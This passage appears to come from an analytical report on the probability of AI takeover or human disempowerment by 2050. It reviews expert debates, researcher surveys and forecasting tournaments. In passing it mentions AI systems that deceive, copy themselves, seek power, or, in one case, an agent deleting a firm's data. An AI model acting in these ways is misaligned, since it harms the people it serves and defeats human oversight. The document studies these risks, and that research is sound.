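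People would then work more like crane operators, who decide where the load goes while the machine lifts it. Narayanan estimated that coding and debugging made up only about a third of a software engineer's work. Even if AI did that third instantly, the engineer would be only 1.5 times as fast, because someone would still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result.

Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. He doubted this would happen, partly because AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers than at creative ones.

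They have also narrowed what they claim slow adoption proves. They summarise the journalist Derek Thompson, who took up their argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), as agreeing about jobs but not about safety. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, accepts that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adapt. Against misuse, it relies instead on resilience, such as better defences for hospitals and power grids. The same concession applies to coups, since a small group with exclusive access to powerful AI wouldn't have to wait for the rest of the economy.

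### Pressure to delegate, and what slows it

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force people to delegate decisions to AI, because a company that checks every one will be slower than a rival that doesn't. But Narayanan reports that many firms that rushed to automate with AI agents have run into unexpected costs and even legal liability, for example when an agent deleted their data. Competition therefore favours delegation only once AI is reliable enough, which may take a long time. After that, liability could also encourage delegation, since a hospital might be sued for letting a doctor overrule the software.

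Humans could lose influence gradually even if AI adoption is slow. *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies, and Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) calls AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. In the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, one participant suggests that chief executives could defer many of their decisions to a collection of narrow AI tools, even if no one had built a general one. Adoption would then look normal, but people might still be losing control of their companies.

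The two sides disagree about how fast adoption has been. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, beginning with the claim that adoption is slow. Those who think adoption is fast often cite how quickly ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that these were mostly curious early users, that the total had apparently only doubled a year later, and that having access to a tool isn't the same as using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

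The reasoning models can also be used to argue the opposite. Their use rose sharply in 2025 when OpenAI's GPT-5 started choosing automatically when to reason at length, so the increase came from a changed default rather than from users slowly learning a new habit. Delegation could spread the same way if, say, accounting software began approving invoices by default.

Laws and institutions do slow the adoption of new technology. Doctors face malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices, and American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost. But these restraints are uneven. Hospitals used Epic's tool even though it missed most cases, and armies in an arms race face no comparable liability. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to weaken the restraints, as judges and regulators come to depend on it and companies lobby for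 looser rules. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking their approach requires.

The hardest question is whether people could take back what they had delegated to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change to leave many chances to correct mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues expect each correction to be harder than the last, because once a job looks likely to be automated, people stop training for it and employers stop funding the training. In the imaginary country above, a government might have to give up most of its revenue to reverse course. The crane comparison is less reassuring here, because a crane operator can see a load starting to slip, but a minister reading a 2,000-page bill drafted by AI probably can't spot the dangerous clause without asking another AI.

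Narayanan and Kapoor's view therefore seems well supported for the next several years, while AI remains unreliable enough that people have to check its work. It is much less reassuring about the 2040s, when checking might have become too slow, expensive or difficult.

### What the two camps agreed on

*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent, was published in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In July 2025 members of both writing teams met at a workshop and looked for strong disagreements about the next few years, but found none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then helped them write a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November.

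They define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both groups think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, with people moving to new tasks as machines take over old ones. They also think the result will not be normal at all if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade.

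So they disagree mainly about when strong AGI might arrive and how. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can create it in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from long use in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, well past 2050. After publishing the scenario, three *AI 2027* authors moved their median dates later: Daniel Kokotajlo from 2028 to 2030, Eli Lifland from 2031 to 2035 and Thomas Larsen from 2031 to 2033.

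The two groups thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Writing in 2025, they also expected AI would not yet be able to discover new science independently in early 2029.

They also agreed on much of the policy. Because nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably share people's aims, and tests often miss the failures, they think people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They want developers to accept independent audits and protect whistleblowers, and governments to watch for rapid AI progress in secret, which both groups consider potentially catastrophic. But Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in outside controls, while *AI 2027* predicts that these will fail as AI becomes superhuman.

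Both groups would also forbid current AI systems to control nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions on their own. *AI 2027* adds that handing over important decisions might make sense later, after rigorous proof that the systems are safe. Kulveit and colleagues would want more than such proof, because people could lose their influence even to AI systems that did exactly what they were told.

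## Surveys of AI researchers

Only a small, unusual group of people write books and papers about AI domination. Surveys cover the much larger group who build and study AI, few of whom have examined the subject closely. The survey results are good evidence of how common the worry is among people who know the technology, but much weaker evidence of whether it is justified.

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, partly about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines (Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Of those who answered, about half called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial and a few called it overwhelming. Later surveys have more respondents and exact probabilities, but their organisers have rarely asked about a takeover so directly.

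### How the choice of respondents changes the answer

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups to take a survey, and 170 replied. The median respondent saw a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, while the median among the 100 most cited AI authors was 2050. Both dates are for Müller and Bostrom's easier version of HLMI. These figures leave out people who ticked "never", as about one in six did when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 90% likely.

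Respondents then had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. On average they gave 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". People sometimes quote the sum, 31%, as the experts' view.

The four groups gave very different probabilities for the extremely bad outcome. People who had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford gave it 24%, those from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI 18%, the most cited authors 8%, and members of the Greek AI association 6%. The Oxford group also had a much higher response rate than the Greek one (65% against 10%) and supplied 72 of the 170 answers. If Müller and Bostrom had weighted the groups equally, the overall figure would have been 14% instead of 18%.

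Some people refuse such surveys because of their opinions. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, told Müller and Bostrom that their survey was biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had also declined, so they pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. These didn't suggest that non-respondents expected HLMI later than respondents did, but three answers are too few to show much.

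### The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the October 2023 survey and was published in a journal in October 2025. The organisers wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. Most questions went to a random subset of participants, so that the organisers could ask more questions and compare different wordings.

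Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for HLMI. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The typical researcher didn't necessarily think HLMI was 50% likely by 2047, because one forecast of 90% and another of 10% also average 50%.

The result also depended on how the question was asked. Some respondents named the year by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% or 90% likely, and their answers put the 50% point in 2040. Others gave the probability that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 or 50 years, and their answers put the 50% point in 2057. Only the first group's answers implied that HLMI was more likely than not by 2050.

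The 2022 survey had put the same point at 2060. The date moved thirteen years in fourteen months, so it may well have moved again since. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote after the 2023 paper had appeared in the journal, still listed the results as "coming soon". The 2023 answers were given before there were AI models that reason at length, and long before AI wrote much of its developers' code.

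### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers when machines would be able to do every task, which they call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and 774 when machines would be able to do every occupation, which they call full automation of labour. The combined forecasts put a 50% chance on the first by 2047 and on the second by 2116. This gap is hard to make sense of. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first.

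The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't peculiar to one sample. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they point out two differences between the questions. One is that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This would make their forecasts earlier if the other group allowed for wars or bans, but it seems unlikely to account for a gap of 69 years.

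The other difference is what came before each question. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work will have obstacles in mind that they wouldn't think of on reading "every task". This seems the better explanation, and the organisers could test it by putting the same preliminary questions before the HLMI question.

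The estimated chance that the technology will exist by 2050 depends heavily on which question researchers were asked. Their answers about tasks imply a chance slightly above 50%. Their answers about occupations imply a chance between 10% and 50%, because those forecasts reach 10% in 2037 and don't reach 50% until 2116.

### What researchers said about extinction and disempowerment

All participants had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. 68% of them thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example. Across all participants, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the average was 9%.

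Each person also got one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Version of the question | People who answered | Gave at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it, at any time | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it, at any time | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

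The claim that between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster comes from these figures and the earlier question, on which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

The median in the second row is higher than in the first, although losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. No one person could consistently give both answers, but different people answered the two questions, and the two groups' answers were very similar. The medians look far apart because people tend to answer in round numbers. The share of people answering 10% or more was 47% for the first question and 51% for the second, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

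Someone who types 5% might also mean something much smaller. In research that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates gave probabilities of extinction from AI that were nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that anyone who meant one in a million would have typed 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave much more than 5%. It also reports that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than others, whereas one would expect lower numbers if reflection made the risk look tiny. These replies are reasonable, but they don't show that a researcher could tell a 5% risk from a 1% risk.

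Respondents had little incentive to forecast accurately. AI Impacts paid them $50 to finish the survey, regardless of how good their forecasts were, and most will die before a forecast for the next hundred years can be checked. Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy where they can, but they have the same problem with distant dates. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that the effects of question wording are evidence against the accuracy of the answers.

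In an earlier survey, in 2019, another team gave 524 researchers from two of the same conferences a similar choice of five outcomes. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was lower, at 2%. AI Impacts had found 5% in 2016, so the gap probably reflects differences between the surveys more than a change in researchers' views.

### Whether worried people answered more often

Several researchers think the AI Impacts survey makes the field look more alarmed than it is. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects their objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume HLMI would exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven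 of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because nobody had specified how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders in the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

Dietterich is right that the question with five outcomes assumes HLMI will exist, which leaves respondents who think it impossible no way to say so. But the three questions about extinction and disempowerment didn't include that assumption, and the answers were about the same. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, because respondents didn't have to describe a mechanism. The 5% could combine engineered viruses, robot armies and a slow loss of jobs, or reflect a vague unease.

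Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised concerns about which researchers answer the survey. She ignored her invitation, as she does most requests from strangers, and suspects that busy senior people do the same. She also noted that AI Impacts hadn't invited authors from the main AI ethics conferences. But seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes. The omission of the ethics conferences is a real gap, though it isn't clear whether including their authors would raise or lower the numbers.

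AI Impacts has a fairly strong reply to the criticism that worried people were more willing to take part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few can have quit because the survey mentioned extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who studied for their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, but those who responded expected HLMI sooner and saw more risk, so more answers from them would have made the results more alarming.

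The best evidence that committed activists didn't produce this result is that respondents who had thought about these effects only "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. But this also means that 5% is what AI researchers answer when they have barely considered the question. Many people had assumed that only a fringe was worried, and the number is more useful as evidence against that assumption than as a measurement of the risk.

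A larger survey suggests less concern. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London questioned 4,260 AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two roughly equal and 9% thought the risks greater. The team's paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), argues that a few powerful voices dominate public debate and draw attention to extreme promises and threats. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, written by Karanam for the same team, says the survey suggests they are not.

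AI Impacts objects that only 4% of the people UCL contacted responded, compared with 15% in its own survey, and that the UCL team reported no attempt to measure the resulting bias. But the two sets of answers are compatible. A researcher can think AI will do more good than harm, worry mostly about misinformation, and still give a 5% chance of catastrophe, as hundreds of respondents to the 2023 survey did.

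### A panel that expects catastrophe within five years

In late 2025 a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The team used the Delphi method, so the experts answered anonymously over three rounds, read one another's reasons and could revise their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society, so they were a broader group than AI researchers.

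In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the panel estimated the chance that each risk would have catastrophic results by late 2030. If companies and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or the ability to copy itself, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power in the hands of those who own or control AI. With practical, cost-effective precautions, these averages fell to 12%, 12% and 11%.

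These numbers are several times higher than the 5% in the AI Impacts survey, even though they cover a much shorter period, mainly because the bar for catastrophe was much lower. Catastrophes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. On Carlsmith's figures, Hurricane Katrina alone would meet the financial threshold. A global dictatorship would also count, although it is plainly much worse, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. An expert who put the chance of catastrophe from power concentration at 18% might have had in mind a permanent world government, or a few monopolies that overcharged their customers by $100 billion.

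Two other features of the survey probably raised the numbers. The team published averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, and asked people to rate only the risks they had expertise in. People who specialize in a risk, such as cyberattacks, are likely to think it serious. Saeri and colleagues also warn against adding the risks together, since one disaster could count under several headings. For comparison, they cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but those tournaments counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed about 800 million people.

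### AI safety leaders, and a call to slow down

People who work on preventing the outcome give the highest estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety surveyed attendees, 59 of whom let them publish their answers. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The survey defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

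The question was similar to the AI Impacts survey's question about the next 100 years, where the median answer was 5%. Most of the difference must come from who answered, though more than two years of fast progress in AI probably contributed. People who think the risk is tiny rarely make a career of studying it or get invited to a summit about it. But the leaders have also thought about the question far longer than the average conference author, so their answers shouldn't be dismissed as only a selection effect. The same problem affects any survey of specialists in a danger that has not yet happened.

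The leaders also understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One did not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans like today's no longer existed. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and not necessarily bad. They would therefore have disagreed about whether a benevolent AI government counted. When asked which risks deserved more effort, 43 of the 59 chose takeover by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, but the leaders leaned slightly towards less effort on preventing takeover by misaligned AI.

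*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. The questions are too different to measure a change, but the answers suggest that researchers have become more cautious. They don't show how likely researchers think domination is, because someone could reasonably want to slow down over a 2% chance of disaster, or mainly out of concern about jobs.

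### Questions about power, and questions about 2050

None of these surveys produced a probability that AI will dominate humanity by 2050. Some organisers asked about loss of power without a useful date, and others gave a date but asked about something else.

| Survey | Did the outcome include loss of power? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Michie's poll, 1972 | Yes, machine takeover | None |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Unclear, "existential catastrophe" | None |
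| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Yes, if as permanent and severe as extinction | None, or 100 years |
| UCL, 2024 | No, benefits against risks | None |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, along with deaths and financial losses | 2030 |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Yes, if permanent | 2100 |

None of these surveys asked only about deaths, as forecasting tournaments more often do. AI Impacts says it can't tell how much of the 5% is for extinction and how much is for disempowerment. Some participants mentioned other disasters in their comments, and AI Impacts thinks the share for literal extinction may be low. Headlines about a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity therefore misreport the result.

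The 5% isn't an upper limit on the probability of domination by 2050 either. Anyone who gives extinction or severe disempowerment within a century a 5% chance should give the same outcome by 2050 no more than that. But they might not consider a world in which AI made all the important decisions and people lived well "similarly severe", even though AI would dominate humanity in it.

Another part of the 2023 survey concerned a date closer to 2050. Grace and colleagues asked roughly 650 people how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was an even chance or better for ten of them. It was lower only for the trait that systems would "take actions to attain power", which is a central step in Carlsmith's argument.

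Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 people how much concern each of eleven troubling scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, until 2053. Of these respondents, 73% thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 47% thought the same of near-full automation that leaves most people economically powerless. When the scenarios were ranked by how many people chose "extreme concern", authoritarian control came third. AI systems with the wrong goals that become very powerful and reduce people's role in decisions came tenth, ahead only of people struggling to find meaning without work.

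Researchers may have thought a scenario deserved concern because it was likely or because it would be terrible, and their answers don't show which. But a takeover of decisions by AI systems with the wrong goals would be worse than most of the scenarios that ranked above it, such as biased hiring software. Its low rank therefore suggests that in 2023 most researchers thought it unlikely to happen by the early 2050s.

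## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Forecasting tournaments involve fewer people than the AI Impacts survey but require much more work from each. The survey paid researchers $50 regardless of their answers and didn't ask them to defend those answers. Tournament participants spend weeks on the questions, write down their reasons, argue with people who disagree and can win money. The organisers also need events that can be checked, so they ask about death tolls instead of "extremely bad" outcomes. This makes the numbers clearer but less useful for estimating the probability of domination, which might not kill anyone.

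### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or disease. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI, so the two totals are probably swapped.

Participants worked through 59 questions in four stages. They made their own forecasts and revised them in teams, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments on both sides. The organisers gave prizes for written reasons that helped other people forecast more accurately.

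Forecasters usually get a score once the outcome is known. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that this takes too long for existential risks, and that it is hard to find short-term events that could stand in for the long-term ones. Forecasters also can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, because nobody would be left to pay them.

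For dates after 2030 the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will forecast. Each participant gave their own probability and also predicted how the superforecasters and the experts would answer. Someone who thought an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 20% likely could say so, but to score well they had to predict that the typical superforecaster would say about 0.7% and the typical expert about 5%.

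This makes sense if the best way to predict a careful group's answer is to work out the right answer yourself, but people can also do well because they know the group. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, and Hadshar reports that this was because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, which may partly explain their scores.

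People with high reciprocal scores also tended to see less risk. The five AI experts who scored best gave a median 0.5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050, a tenth of the median for all 30. If reciprocal scores predict long-range accuracy, the lower forecasts deserve more weight. But nobody will know for decades whether they do, and five people is a very small sample.

### What the two groups forecast

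The organisers asked about AI catastrophe, with its threshold of 10% of humanity, and extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 survivors. These were the median answers:

| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
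| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The bar for a catastrophe was very high. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that the Black Death and Genghis Khan's armies each killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades, so it isn't clear that anything in recorded history would qualify.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed about how likely AI was to kill very large numbers of people by 2050, and also about how likely such a catastrophe was to end in extinction. The experts' median was about seven times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 37 times theirs for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median is only a rough guide, but it suggests that superforecasters expected about one AI catastrophe in 24 to end in extinction, while experts expected more than one in five to.

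The superforecasters and experts disagreed about the risk from AGI as well as how soon it would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. This raised the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters' estimate assuming AGI was still only half the experts' original estimate.

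Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in months of argument. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over the 59 questions. He had wanted to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also noticed no one with substantial machine-learning expertise, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

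The Forecasting Research Institute asked a few forecasters again in May 2023, after OpenAI had released GPT-4, and most of them did not change their forecasts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions, so later results don't settle who was right either.

The superforecasters considered AI risk important despite giving it a low probability. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 1.83%, more than twice their figure for an AI catastrophe. But when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among different risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

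### Did the background material produce the 5%?

The organisers gave participants a list of earlier estimates of AI risk. A reader of Hadshar's post counted seven estimates, four of them exactly 5%. The others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The reader suspected that the experts had anchored on 5%, meaning they were reluctant to move far from a number they had just seen.

The experts' median for catastrophe by 2050 was 5%, but their medians for the other dates and outcomes ranged from 0.02% to 12%, which is hard to explain by attachment to one number. The superforecasters received the same list and gave much lower estimates. They may be better at resisting this kind of bias, but that would be difficult to show from these results.

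Anchoring might also have lowered the estimates. One participant, who put extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated Carlsmith's estimate and the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% as the highest respectable estimates and hadn't wanted to exceed them. The organisers could have tested both ideas by giving a random half of the participants a different list. The material may well have affected the answers, but without such a test it isn't clear in which direction.

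The choice of experts is probably a bigger problem. The same reader notes that 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many of the experts came from a community already worried about AI. With only 30 AI experts, inviting a few different people could have noticeably changed the median.

Some participants also complained about careless answers. One recalled people who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and someone who predicted that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. A few such answers have little effect on a median, but they suggest that some participants didn't think hard about their forecasts during those months.

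### A panel that answers repeatedly

The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is a series of monthly surveys planned to last three years. The institute surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says the aim is to record the full range of opinion, and the reasons for it, instead of relying on anecdotes. The institute can also ask the same people the same question again to see whether they change their minds.

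LEAP's panel is much broader than the group of 30 AI experts from 2022. *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, of whom 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. The institute also questioned 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Because fewer than a quarter of the experts were computer scientists, the "median expert" on this panel may well never have trained a model.

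Many of the panel's forecasts are conditional on slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, writing novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, finding new cures for cancer and doing years of research in days or weeks. The moderate scenario lies between these. Asking for a forecast in each scenario lets the institute partly separate people's views on how fast AI will progress from their views on its effects.

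The Forecasting Research Institute at first misreported the experts' answers about these scenarios. In November 2025, its *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% probability and slow progress 28%. The institute had instead asked the experts to predict what percentage of panelists would say, when the time came, that each scenario best matched the real world.

The share of a panel that an expert expects to call AI progress rapid can be very different from the chance they give that most of the panel will. Suppose one expert is sure that progress by 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both would give 23% as the expected share, but the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

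Readers pointed out the error, and a blogger called titotal explained it in detail and talked to the institute about it. The institute then corrected the report and the post to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The data hadn't changed, but anyone who had used 23% as the chance of rapid progress had used the wrong number.

### The chance of AGI by 2050

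In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a strong professional (the 90th percentile) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

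The experts gave a median probability of 80% that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, they gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The forecast implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, although the institute's description of it, "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", is easy to read as 50%. The date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the chance is 80% × 50%. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions, and the person with the middle answer to one may not have the middle answer to the other.

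The 40% is lower than the chance, slightly above 50%, that the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave to HLMI by 2050, even though HLMI includes physical work and should be harder to achieve. One reason may be that the panel includes many economists and policy researchers. Another is that its question requires an affordable product and the agreement of most panelists, either of which could come years after the first capable system. (In the 2022 tournament, the organisers left it to Nick Bostrom to say whether AGI existed.)

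These forecasts may already be too cautious. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

### Catastrophe in slow and rapid worlds

The Forecasting Research Institute's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, covered major risks, and the institute planned to follow it with one about benefits. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the institute, gives the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe under slow and rapid progress, with catastrophe defined by the same 10% death toll as in the 2022 tournament. The forecasts in the last column, which are not conditional on the pace of progress, come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

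| AI catastrophe | Slow progress by 2030 | Rapid progress by 2030 | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

Readers can combine the first two columns using their own estimate of how likely rapid progress is. Someone who gives it a 20% chance, and assumes progress is otherwise slow, gets 0.2 × 5% plus 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8% by 2050. A 50% chance gives 3%, and the panel's own 2% matches a 25% chance.

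That 25% is not a reliable estimate of the panel's opinion, because the calculation leaves out the moderate scenario. If moderate progress has a 50% chance and carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, rapid progress needs only a 12.5% chance to give the same total risk. The same calculation for 2100, again without the moderate scenario, implies a 37.5% chance of rapid progress by 2030, although that chance should be the same whichever date the catastrophe forecast covers. People don't answer by doing this arithmetic, and their median answers need not be consistent with it even if they did.

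Even so, the example shows how much depends on the speed of AI progress. Someone certain of rapid progress by 2030 would still get only 5% by 2050 from the panel's figures. The AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026 gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment this century, so they must disagree with the panel about more than speed. Either they expect worse outcomes once AI is that capable, or much of their 25% is for futures in which people lose power but survive.

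The slow column also includes worlds where AI advances rapidly after 2030, because the scenario only describes AI in that year. A world where AI is still an assistant in 2030 but surpasses everyone in 2038 counts as slow. Some of the 1% probably comes from such worlds.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario, compared with about 30% in the slow one.

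The panel's 2% by 2050 is well below the 5% that experts gave in 2022. The institute asked a different and much narrower group that year, so the difference does not show that experts have become less worried.

### Smaller disasters and government responses

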